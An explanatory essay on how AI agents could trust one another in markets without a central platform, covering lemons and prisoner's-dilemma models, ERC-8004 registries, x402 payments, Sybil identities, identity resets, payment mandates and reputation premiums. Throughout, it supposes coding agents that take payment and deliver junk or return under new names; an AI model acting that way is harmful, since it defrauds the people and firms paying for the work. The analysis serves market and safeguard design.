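# Trust and collaboration among AI agents in markets without a central platform

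## What a platform does for trust, and what is missing without one

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, buy and sell without a person approving each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it to work. In an agent-centric market, agents find, hire and pay one another directly, and no single operator can admit, rank, punish or expel them. Most online trade instead goes through a platform, a company such as eBay, Amazon or the freelance site Upwork that runs a marketplace and sets and enforces its rules. Strangers can trade there largely because the platform does this work. Researchers and payment companies have proposed ways to do it without a platform, including public registers of agents and deposits that participants lose if they cheat.

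### A $100 job

Suppose a small accounting firm needs a program to move its old invoices into a new system. Its purchasing agent has $100 to spend, and a coding agent it has never dealt with offers to do the job. The purchasing agent can read the offer and look at some samples, but it does not know who owns the coding agent, which AI model it runs on, or how much testing it does. The coding agent may be bad at the work, or it may be capable of the work but take the money without doing it.

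Hidden quality can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed this with used cars, where a lemon is a bad car that looks like any other. The same model applies to coding agents, with its numbers turned into dollars. Suppose the invoice job costs a coding agent between $0 and $200 in computing and testing, with costs spread evenly over that range and better work costing more. If the work is worth one and a half times its cost to the buyer, all of these agents ought to find work. But the buyer cannot tell them apart, so it has to offer them all the same price. At $100, the agents whose work costs more than $100 stay away. The rest have an average cost of $50, so their work is worth $75 on average and the buyer has overpaid. If the buyer lowers its offer to $75, the best of the remaining agents leave too, and the average job is worth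 about $56. At any price *p*, the agents willing to work have an average cost of *p*/2, so their work is worth 3*p*/4 on average. This is always less than the price, so no trade takes place.

The harm arises because only the coding agents know the quality of their work. If they knew as little about it as the buyer does, the average job would cost them $100 and be worth $150 to the buyer, and any price in between would suit both sides. The collapse also depends on fairly small gains from trade. If the buyer valued the work at more than twice its cost, this market would survive. Complete collapse is therefore an extreme case, and Akerlof, who chose cars because they are easy to picture, did not claim that his model was realistic. More usually, good sellers cannot get a fair price and some of them stop selling. Akerlof counts that lost business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the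 cheated buyers lose.

The temptation to cheat remains even when quality is known. If the purchasing agent knows that the coding agent can write the program, each side still has to decide whether to keep its half of the bargain. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The table lists the purchasing agent's score first.

| | Coding agent delivers a working program | Coding agent sends junk |
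|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Purchasing agent withholds payment** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores 1 when nothing of value changes hands, and 2 when both trade honestly. If one side takes what an honest partner provides and gives nothing in return, the cheater scores 3 and the partner scores 0.

If the buyer pays, the coding agent scores 3 for sending junk and 2 for sending a working program. If the buyer withholds payment, it scores 1 for junk and 0 for a working program, so junk is better by 1 either way. The purchasing agent faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and score 1, though an honest deal would have given each of them 2. Paying first does not help, because the coding agent still does better by sending junk once it has the money, and a purchasing agent that can work this out won't pay. An unenforced promise does not help either. This reasoning assumes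 that the agents are strangers who meet only once and care only about their own scores. Traders who expect to meet again have a reason to be honest, and some people (perhaps some AI agents too) are honest even when cheating would score higher.

### What the platform adds

Akerlof observed that moneylenders in poor countries lend only where they can easily enforce the debt or know the borrower personally. A shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay, but hesitated to give it to others. A platform sells knowledge of the other party and enforcement of agreements to people who have never met.

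If the accounting firm had used a freelance platform, the platform would first have checked the seller's identity, perhaps against a bank account or an identity document. It would have matched the job to suitable sellers, ranked them, and shown their ratings from earlier customers. It would have held the $100 until the firm accepted the program. It could have refunded the money if the program did not run, and it would have settled any dispute about whether it ran. It could also have closed the account of a seller who kept failing.

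Ranking and ratings deal mainly with hidden quality. Held payments, refunds, dispute rulings and expulsion change the scores in the table above. A penalty of more than 1 for cheating is enough to make honesty the better choice, provided it is certain to be imposed. With a penalty of 1.5, cheating an honest partner brings 1.5, less than the 2 from honest trade, and cheating a cheat brings minus 0.5, less than the 0 from being honest with one. All these measures depend on identity checks, since a bad rating or an expulsion means little to a seller who can come back under another name.

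Kevin Boudreau and Andrei Hagiu, who study platforms, describe them as private regulators. A platform sets prices, decides who may enter, writes the contracts, designs the software through which people deal with one another, chooses what information they see and defines good quality. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) describes a case that Xiang Hui, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu studied. eBay gives its better sellers a "Top-Rated" badge in search results. The company came to think that the badge depended too heavily on customers' feedback, because a seller who followed every rule could still lose it because of a courier strike, so it redesigned the badge. Without a central platform, nobody can make that kind of correction for the whole market at once.

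A platform also has a motive to police sellers that the individual sellers lack. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found in eBay's data that buyers may judge the whole site by a single transaction. One bad seller can therefore drive customers away from all the others, and most of the loss falls on those other sellers and on eBay, which earns money from all of them. They also found that ratings are biased, so eBay cannot rely on customers alone to police sellers. They built a measure of seller quality that people on the site could not see, and argue, partly from a field experiment, that a platform gains by finding and promoting its better sellers.

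Platforms create trust through ratings and by promising to compensate buyers when purchases go wrong. Hui and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, could separate the two effects because eBay added such a guarantee, called buyer protection, to a marketplace that already had reputation badges. Sellers then earned a smaller premium for having a badge, since buyers who can get their money back have less need to pay more for a seller with a good reputation. Sellers' quality rose, which suggests that the guarantee reduced the temptation to cut corners. Low-quality sellers also left the site at a higher rate, which eased the problem of hidden quality. Hui and colleagues estimate that buyer protection raised total welfare by 2.9%.

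That figure measures what a guarantee added to everything else eBay was already doing, so it probably understates what a market would lose by having no platform at all. It does suggest that a market that copies only the ratings leaves out something valuable. But *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013), a study of early online trade in China, models a marketplace that uses buyer protection to make buyers more willing to trust, and finds that the protection may reduce trust in equilibrium, once everybody has adjusted to it. This is presumably because buyers who feel safe choose less carefully, which helps careless sellers. On eBay the guarantee came with a company that could watch sellers and remove them. An agent-centric market that pays refunds out of a common pool and can remove nobody might end up closer to the outcome modelled in the Chinese study.

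The drawback of relying on a platform for these services is the power it gains. Akerlof argued in 1970 that private institutions that solve the problem of hidden quality tend to be large, and so become "concentrations of power - with ill consequences of their own". His example was India's managing agencies, merchant houses whose reputation for honesty drew investors into new ventures. When such a reputation is scarce, its owner can charge a monopoly price for it.

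### From closed to open

Real markets differ in how much one company controls them, and a useful test is who could stop the coding agent from trading. eBay and Upwork are at the closed end of the scale because each platform could do this alone.

Shopping assistants rely somewhat less on a central platform. A standard from OpenAI and Stripe lets people buy from a merchant inside a conversation with an AI assistant. The merchants are independent businesses with their own names and refund policies, but the company behind the assistant is still an intermediary between them and the customer.

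The card networks are around the middle. Neither Mastercard nor Visa runs a shop or ranks sellers, but both can keep an agent off their network. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Mastercard lets only registered agents transact, and that Visa has set up a directory to help merchants tell verified agents from other automated traffic. Birch, who writes about digital identity, welcomes these schemes but points out that they establish only that an agent is registered with a network. Neither scheme gives an agent credentials that carry legal weight outside that network and show whom it acts for and how far its authority goes.

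Payment standards that any software can use are nearer the open end. The main one is x402, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It makes payment part of an ordinary web request. A program asks a server for data, pays the price in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar) and receives the data. The payment goes through a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. No one has to approve the buyer or the seller. Open registers of agents, such as ERC-8004, a 2025 standard on the Ethereum blockchain, also require no approval. Companies are still involved, however. Much of the traffic runs on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, and most of it uses a stablecoin issued by one firm, Circle.

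The most independent agents are so far mainly a proposal. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that issue their own identities, hold their own money and buy their own computing power, with no human sponsor.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, sort agent economies by two other criteria: whether the economy was designed or arose without a plan, and how easily events inside it affect the human economy outside, which they call its permeability. They expect that without deliberate action the result will be unplanned and highly permeable. Permeability is separate from who controls the market. A researcher could build an agent-centric market with play money that affects nothing outside it, while a closed platform can be closely tied to people's savings. But permeability makes a failure of trust more harmful, because when a coding agent cheats a purchasing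 agent in a permeable market, a real accounting firm loses $100.

### When the traders are AI agents

Firms cheat too, and a buyer often has no platform to turn to when they do. Most firms stay honest because a firm is hard to abandon. It has a registered name, staff, perhaps premises, and a bank account that a court can reach, while an AI agent has very little of this.

An agent can take a new name instantly. On a blockchain, Xu notes, anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys (a secret one for signing and a public one for checking the signature) has an identity and can start trading without anyone's approval. An agent's owner can also make a thousand copies of it that look like independent competitors and praise one another's work. The owner can also alter the agent overnight, so a coding agent that earned its good record with an expensive model may now be running on a cheap one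 under the same name and ratings. A firm's standards can slip too, but rarely all at once and without any of its staff noticing.

It is also unclear what a cheated buyer could recover from the agent. Xu argues that nobody can shame an agent into good behaviour, or jail or fine it in any meaningful way, and concludes that enforcement has to come from the software that handles the deal. Birch starts from much the same premise ("Agents do not have money, rights or liabilities") but concludes that behind every agent is a legal entity whose account pays the bill, so the task is to find out who that is. Birch seems to be right about agents that shop with a registered card. On an open network, such a person or company may well exist, but the accounting firm may have no means of finding it, and the trail can end at a shell company. In that case, according to Birch, the agent's credential is properly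 signed but identifies nobody.

Some of these differences could make trust easier. A buyer can give an agent fifty trial tasks before hiring it, which few human freelancers would accept. If two agents are identical copies, the record of one is good evidence about the other. But the buyer still has to verify the agent's identity, to know that the agent doing the job is the one that passed the trial or a copy of the one with the record.

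Card fees and human dispute handling are also too expensive for very small jobs. Xu gives $0.001 as a plausible price for a single answer from an AI model, but card processors commonly charge a minimum of about 30 cents per payment. Having an employee look into a complaint would cost even more, so any substitute for a platform's dispute process has to be automatic for jobs this small.

### The proposed substitutes

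Several of the platform's jobs are turning into separate businesses. In *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Walsh reports the view of Ramesh Raskar, who leads Project NANDA, an MIT effort to keep the network of agents open. Raskar thinks the larger opportunity lies in services for agents, including identity and discovery systems, reputation services, insurance, and help with disputes. The table lists the main substitutes available for each platform function.

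| What a platform does | Proposed substitute | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| Checks identity | Public registers; attestations, which are signed statements about an agent from a person, an organisation or a secure chip | A new identity can cost almost nothing |
| Matches and ranks | Open directories, which agents search for themselves | Someone still has to decide what comes first in the list |
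| Publishes ratings | Shared records of past jobs, open to any agent | Owners can rate their own agents |
| Holds payment | Escrow in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money by fixed rules | The program has to know whether the work is good |
| Refunds buyers | Stakes, which are deposits a seller forfeits for cheating; insurance | Money tied up in deposits is expensive for honest sellers too |
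| Settles disputes | Automatic checks, private arbitration, courts | Small jobs cannot bear the cost of a judge |
| Expels cheats | Loss of reputation, shared blocklists | The cheat may return under another name |

Matching looks like the easiest of these to replace, and some economists and technologists argue that easy communication between agents will remove the need for platforms. Payment is harder to replace. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to carry out a computation and deposits the price in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money, so neither agent has to trust the other. This is convincing when a program can check that the computation is correct, but not for the invoice program, because there is no cryptographic proof that a program does what an accountant had in mind.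 It may run perfectly on the samples and then garble every invoice in a foreign currency.

### How much agents trade on their own

By late 2026 agents were making many payments in the open part of the market, most of them tiny. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cites the analytics company Chainalysis, which counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by the middle of 2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. Agents typically buy computing power, fresh web data and automated software checks.

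The dollar totals are modest. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume at roughly $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, or about 14 cents each. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, counts about $52.7 million over 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains, but concludes that most of this volume does not come from AI agents and that much of it is not commerce. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of payments cannot measure adoption, because interested parties can manufacture payments.

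Deals in which one agent hires another, as in the invoice example, are rarer still. The tracking site ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* lists 413,569 jobs between agents on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents in all. If both figures cover the same jobs, that is about $2.40 a job. These numbers need some caution because the networks do not publish values on a common basis. The site tried to reach 2,040 computers listed as hosting agents, and 270 answered.

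At such prices, trust matters little. A buyer that pays 10 cents for bad data loses only 10 cents and can go to another seller, so the growth of x402 is weak evidence that strangers' agents can rely on one another for a $100 job. AI agents do make larger purchases, but the prominent examples run through big companies. Meta said in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200, according to Birch. By July, Visa had live agent transactions in Europe with more than 30 card issuers and merchants.

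## Identity: who an agent is and what it costs to start again

Blocklists, lawsuits and certificates, like ratings and expulsion, fail when a cheat can change its name. A blocklist excludes only the names on it, a lawsuit needs an identifiable defendant, and a certificate that a coding agent passed a test is useless to a buyer who cannot tell whether this is the agent that passed. Escrow and deposits work if the name lasts until the job ends and the money moves. Even then, a buyer choosing among a hundred sellers wants to know how each behaved in recent jobs, which requires names that last from one job to the next.

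On an open network, where a name is just a pair of cryptographic keys, an owner can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one (an identity reset). An owner can also run many names at once, called Sybil identities, and pass them off as separate traders.

### When names are free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), written in the early days of online auctions, models how a market works when traders can easily replace their names. In each round, a large group of traders is paired at random. If both traders in a pair cooperate, each scores 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1. If both cheat, each scores 0. After every round, some traders leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

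If traders cannot change their names, honesty is easy to sustain. Everybody cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the last round, and cheats anyone who did not. A trader who misbehaves then gains 1 today and loses 2 in the next round. If new names are free, that trader can keep the gain and avoid the loss by returning as a newcomer.

In theory, collective punishment stops agents from cheating and starting again under a new identity. If anyone ever cheats, everybody stops cooperating for good. But then a single mistake would end all trade, and in a large group somebody makes one in almost every round. A more robust arrangement is to treat newcomers worse than established traders. A newcomer has to cooperate with established traders, who sometimes cheat it without being punished. An established trader who is thinking of cheating and starting again then has to expect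 the same treatment a second time.

Honest newcomers lose out too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If a fraction α of the traders leaves each round, the average score per round falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α). The market loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced if traders stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14% if they stay for four.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour does noticeably better than one in which established traders cheat newcomers. Established traders have to do better than newcomers by some margin, or traders would gain by cheating and returning under a new identity. Letting them cheat newcomers creates that margin with the least waste. Compared with mutual cooperation, it leaves the newcomer worse off by 2 but the pair worse off by only 1 in total, whereas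 if both refused to cooperate, the newcomer would lose 1 and the pair would lose 2.

Real dues are usually milder than this. On eBay, a seller might hold back the goods until a new buyer's cheque had cleared, and new sellers had to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, a trader with no reputation sent their card first and risked getting nothing back. A new coding agent might do its first few jobs at half price. Such dues deter a cheat only if they cost more than the cheat can steal, and unpaid work costs an AI agent's owner very little. If $20 of free work is enough to earn trust with a $100 job, an owner can repeat the theft indefinitely under new identities.

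An entry fee for each new name is simpler, and nobody has to judge anyone's conduct to collect it, but it hurts poor traders more than rich ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, traders stay for ten rounds on average, and losing the same amount of money hurts rich traders a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once brings an extra payoff of 1, so the fee has to hurt a rich trader by about 1 to deter cheating. The same fee would hurt a poor trader by about 100, ten times what that trader could hope to earn in the market.

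### One owner, many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about networks that keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single stranger can lose or alter it. This protection fails if one party controls all the computers. A purchasing agent runs the same risk if it hires three agents to check the invoice program and all three belong to the coding agent's owner.

Without a trusted authority to vouch that each name belongs to a different party, the only direct evidence that two names have different owners is that they do something together that one owner could not do alone. The purchasing agent might send every name a hard computational puzzle at the same time and allow one minute to solve it. Even then, an owner with a thousand times the computing power of the smallest honest trader can pass as a thousand traders. If the agent tests the names one after another,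 the owner can pass as any number of traders by reusing the same computer. Letting accepted names vouch for new ones does not help either, because an attacker that controls enough names to meet the vouching requirement can add as many more as it likes.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large network could meet. The authority can be easy to overlook, as in one storage network of the time that identified computers by their internet addresses and so relied on ICANN, which oversees how those addresses are assigned. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists trusted certification as the most common remedy and the only one that could eliminate the attack. But someone has to make sure that each party gets exactly one certificate, and in practice that takes a manual or in-person check, which is slow and can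 be expensive.

This result concerns ruling out Sybil identities entirely, but a market can tolerate a few of them. An owner will not create a name that costs more than it earns. The practical question for an agent-centric market is therefore how much an extra name costs, which raises the problem with entry fees again.

### What counts as the same agent

An AI agent can keep its name while becoming something different from what earlier customers rated, whereas a person who changes names is still the same person.

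An owner may run a thousand copies of an agent under one name. The copies share a track record, which is reasonable as long as they are identical, but some may have different tools or instructions, and a buyer sees only their average performance. If each copy has its own name instead, outsiders will struggle to tell the copies from Sybil identities.

The owner can also replace the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes an identity record that links the operator, the model or software version, the authority of the agent's wallet, its permitted tasks and its past behaviour. A buyer could then give less weight to ratings from before a change of model. This would help only if the owner reports the change honestly or somebody else can check which version is running.

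Finally, the owner can sell the name. On ERC-8004, an identity is a token that its holder can transfer. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, notes that the reputation goes with it. A cheat could therefore buy a clean record instead of earning one. But such sales could also encourage honesty. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which traders stay honest until they leave the market, because they can sell a good name when they go.

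Buyers can look up transfers on the blockchain, but a transfer is not always a sale. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so it seems to have been handing them out to users. An owner can also sell an identity by selling its secret key, which leaves no public record. The new owner has to trust the old one not to keep a copy.

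*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) draws a distinction that underlies all these cases, between protocol identity and economic identity. A protocol identity is a lasting name in a technical system, while an economic identity is a person or organisation that others can hold to account and make pay. A new protocol identity may be almost free, but Gatta and colleagues argue that a reset costs more than the registration fee, because the agent also loses the business its old record would have brought in and has to find customers again. Even an anonymous owner can therefore have a reason to stay honest, as long as the name's record is worth more than the owner could steal.

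### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a protocol that gives agents an identity no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without already trusting each other. It consists of three registries, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can read: one for identities, one for ratings and one for checks of agents' work.

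To let customers find the coding agent, its owner calls a function in the Identity Registry, which creates a token and gives the agent a number. That number, combined with the blockchain's number and the registry's address, identifies the agent worldwide. The token points to a registration file, which the owner writes and can change later. The file contains a name, a description, the addresses at which other software can reach the agent and, optionally, the kinds of evidence it offers of its trustworthiness. The owner can also designate a wallet for payments, but has to prove control of it with a signature. If the owner transfers the token, the registry deletes the wallet's address from its records.

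The accounting firm's purchasing agent finds this entry, reads the file and looks up the agent in the Reputation Registry, where almost anyone can leave a rating and fake ratings are easy to produce. For more important work, the coding agent can ask a named validator, through the Validation Registry, to check what it has done. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof, and then records a score from 0 to 100. The firm pays outside the standard, for instance through x402, and can then post its own rating with proof that it paid.

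Only part of this is in use. The identity and ratings registries went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no Validation Registry running by mid-May on the main networks it studied. In September, Singh wrote that the developers had withdrawn the Validation Registry to rework it.

The Identity Registry also establishes very little about an agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the standard, acknowledges that it ties the file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. An owner does not have to give a real name either. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposal for a fuller identity record, criticises ERC-8004 as too lightweight to support commerce. ERC-8004 is deliberately light and is meant for other services to build on by adding scoring and checks.

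### Who has registered

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They checked whether each had a registration file in the correct format, and whether the file declared at least one service other software could contact.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
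| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

That comes to roughly 12,000 agents with a valid file and a service, or about 7% of the total. Probably fewer would answer a request, since a file can list a service that does not work. Most of the hosts on ASPERN's list, for instance, did not answer.

More than half of the registrations on Ethereum have no link to a file, and bulk transactions created 48% of them. Owners who add a link later nearly always do so within a day, so most of the empty entries will probably stay empty. On BNB Smart Chain, the files are mostly valid but rarely list a service, and two templates account for 85% of the agents that have a usable description.

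Some of this is innocent. An owner may reserve a name before the agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their users, which also helps explain why a few accounts hold so many identities. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide those that fail. The test would make the directory much more useful but would do little about resets. A cheat who registers again needs a valid file and a working service to find its next victim, so it will pass the test.

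### Tying an agent to its principal

The alternative is to link each agent to a person or company that others can find. Banks have to identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and payment companies now talk about "know your agent" checks. A full check would establish who the principal is, whether the agent acts for it, and what the agent is allowed to do.

A payment mandate covers the last of these. It states what the agent may buy, such as one invoice program for no more than $100 before the end of the month, and the principal signs it with a cryptographic key. The seller or the card company can check the signature and refuse any purchase outside those limits. If the principal later denies having agreed to the purchase, the mandate provides a record to consult.

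The companies behind these schemes are trying to agree on common standards. FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords, announced on 28 April that it would develop these standards. It argued that existing login systems assume a human user, so services have no reliable standard way to check who authorised an agent's action and within what limits. One FIDO group is working on how people delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise those agents. Another is working on payments, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. In May, FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* still described the specifications as under development.

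The card networks already register agents without waiting for a common standard, but their schemes still lack the portable proof of identity and authority that Birch found missing.

Most of this work protects sellers and card issuers from a rogue buyer. With a mandate, the coding agent's owner can be confident that the accounting firm has agreed to spend $100. The firm learns nothing from the mandate about the coding agent's skill or who would refund the money if the program failed, so it also needs a check on the seller.

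Even a thorough check would not stop cheats from returning under new identities, because they can set up new companies. But setting up a company takes longer and costs more than creating a key, and it leaves a paper trail. That may well be enough to protect $100 jobs, since a cheat would have to steal several times under each new name to cover the cost of setting up the company.

### What verification costs

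Friedman and Resnick saw reasons to keep anonymity available, since online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without it and some people want to keep their purchases private. Privacy also matters for agents, which may make hundreds of small purchases a day. If each purchase carried a verified name, data sellers could piece together what a firm was researching before it had announced anything.

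Identity checks also exclude people. Like an entry fee, the paperwork burdens some traders more than others. A student with a good coding agent but no registered company might fail a check that a well-funded fraudster with a shell company would pass.

Whoever runs the checks gains power over who can trade. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the other group at its launch. Google is transferring ownership of AP2 to FIDO so that no one platform controls it, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*. The transfer should make it easier for other companies to build on the protocol, but it does not determine whose signatures merchants will accept. If most merchants accept only agents on a card network's list, being left off that list will be much like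 expulsion from a platform.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise that keeps much of the privacy. An intermediary issues each person one certificate per market, without learning which name the person will use there. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. A trader writes a new trading name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with a real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not already had a certificate for this market, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the trader can use to prove that the trading name is the only certified one its owner has in that market. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does this electronically.

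A certificate lets traders start out trusted, pay no dues and keep their real names private, but they have to wait a while before using their new name, or the intermediary could guess whose it is from the timing. Traders who don't want a certificate can still use ordinary names, though others will treat them warily.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the principal, since otherwise every copy of an agent could claim one. The intermediary would also need a rule for companies, because a company, unlike a person, could get more certificates by creating subsidiaries. The intermediary would still be a central authority, as Douceur's argument implies it must be, and it could still turn applicants away, but it would not know which trader was which.

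## When a good reputation is worth more than cheating

Suppose the coding agent's name lasts, and every possible customer learns correctly whether it delivered a working program or junk. Its future business may then be worth more than it could steal today, depending on how often customers return, how much they pay, and how quickly the agent could win the same business under a new name.

### Two agents that keep meeting

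The simplest case has only two traders, the accounting firm's purchasing agent and the coding agent. On every job they face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each scores 2 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. After each job, they do business again with probability δ. Each is honest until the other cheats, and then cheats on every later job.

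An agent that cheats under this rule gains 1 point today, because it scores 3 instead of 2. It then loses 1 point at every later meeting, because it scores 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later meetings is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Honesty scores at least as well as cheating if this number is at least 1, so δ has to be at least one half. The threat is also believable, because once one agent cheats at every meeting, the other can do no better than cheat back.

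The threshold rises if one job is much bigger than the rest. Cheating on a job ten times the usual size gains 10 points, so the agents need to expect ten more ordinary meetings, which requires δ to be at least 10/11, or about 91%. Agents that stay honest over a series of $100 jobs may therefore cheat on the first $1,000 job.

Permanent retaliation is also harsh, since one late delivery that looks like cheating ends cooperation for good. If the agents forgive each other after two bad meetings, δ has to be at least 62%, and if they forgive after one, no value of δ is high enough. Even when δ is high, two agents that cheat from the start have no reason to stop, because neither gains by being honest alone.

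### Paying extra for a good name

In a large market, two traders may never meet again, but a cheat can still lose other customers who hear about it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep firms honest without courts. They assumed ideal conditions for reputation, in which buyers share everything they learn at no cost, nobody buys again from a firm that has cheated, and the cheat cannot return under a new name. Even then, they found that firms would cheat if competition had pushed the price down to the cost of good work, because a firm that makes no profit on its future sales loses nothing when those sales disappear.

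The price of good work must therefore exceed its cost. Klein and Leffler call the difference "protection money," which buyers pay to get what they were promised. A buyer who understands this will be suspicious of a low price, because a seller with no profit to lose has no reason to stay honest.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that this premium also repays sellers for the cost of building a reputation. An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), derives its size in a few steps. Suppose a good invoice program costs the coding agent $80 to make, and the worst program it could get away with costs $20. If it sells junk at the price *p* of a good program and then leaves the market, it earns *p* − 20 once. If it keeps doing good work, it earns *p* − 80 on this job and on every later one.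 Let *r* be the interest rate between one job and the next. The honest income is then worth (*p* − 80)(1 + *r*)/*r* today, and it matches the profit from cheating when

*p* = 80 + *r*(80 − 20).

If *r* is 1%, the price is $80.60, so a premium of 60 cents is enough, which is encouraging for agents that do many jobs in quick succession. But the premium grows if buyers are slow to notice bad work. If the program garbles foreign invoices and nobody finds out until twenty jobs later, the agent collects the higher price in the meantime, and the price needed to keep it honest rises to about $93. If buyers detect only one bad job in ten, that price is $86. An owner who doubts the agent has much of a future also needs a larger premium. A 10% chance after each job that a better model will take all its customers has about the same effect as an interest rate of 11%, which puts the price near $87.

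Shapiro's model treats newcomers much as Friedman and Resnick's does. A new seller can charge only $20 for its first job, because at any higher price cheats would enter the market, sell junk once and leave. An honest newcomer loses $60 on that job and then earns an extra 60 cents on each later one, a return of 1% per job on the $60 it lost. Established sellers therefore seem to overcharge, but they are only recovering their loss on the first job.

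Klein and Leffler noticed that a premium attracts competitors, who cannot undercut the price without losing buyers' confidence. They expect firms to compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless to anyone else, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. A firm loses the value of this spending if its customers leave, so the spending works like collateral. A stake has a similar effect, except that an honest seller eventually gets the money back.

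### The premium on eBay

John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a rating score above 2,000, with only one negative rating. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which Swanson put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. Buyers could not tell that the same dealer was behind all the names.

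Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name, or roughly $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. Lots also sold more often under the established name (63%) than under the new ones (56%). The premium estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from slightly below zero to about 18%. Some of the premium may also reflect buyers' own experience with Swanson, since his earlier customers bid more often under the established name than under the new ones.

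Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether a premium of this size was enough to deter cheating. But they compared an old name with new ones, so their figure is roughly what a seller would lose per sale by cheating and starting again under a new name. If a seller takes $15 and sends nothing, the lost premium would cancel out the gain after about twelve sales. A dealer who sells dozens of lots a week would therefore be foolish to cheat on one. But cheating on forty lots at once could bring in up to $600, which equals the premium on about 500 sales, or about twelve weeks' worth at forty sales a week. During the twelve-week experiment, the new names collected up to 17 positive ratings and the price gap showed no sign of narrowing, so the dealer might lose slightly more than the theft brought in.

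In a smaller test, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings and compared 35 more pairs of lots, but found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. They suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and did not click through to the details. If so, a bad record would do little to deter cheating, because most buyers would not see it.

### The last job

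Suppose the accounting firm hires the coding agent for ten jobs, and both know there will be no more. On the tenth job, neither has any future business to protect, so both cheat. Being honest on the ninth job then cannot earn better treatment on the tenth, so both cheat on the ninth too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the eighth job and so on back to the first.

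People, however, cooperate in long games with a known end about as much as in games with an uncertain end until the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. One possible reason is that a little doubt about the other player is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the purchasing agent is unsure whether the coding agent will always cheat or will be honest until somebody cheats it. The purchasing agent could cheat throughout, or it could start honestly, retaliate if cheated, and otherwise cheat only on the last job. Over ten jobs, the second plan scores 9 points more against the honest type and 1 point less against the cheat, so it is the better plan if the chance of meeting the honest type is at least one in ten. With two jobs left, the chance would have to be at least one in two, which is consistent with cooperation tending to fail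 near the end.

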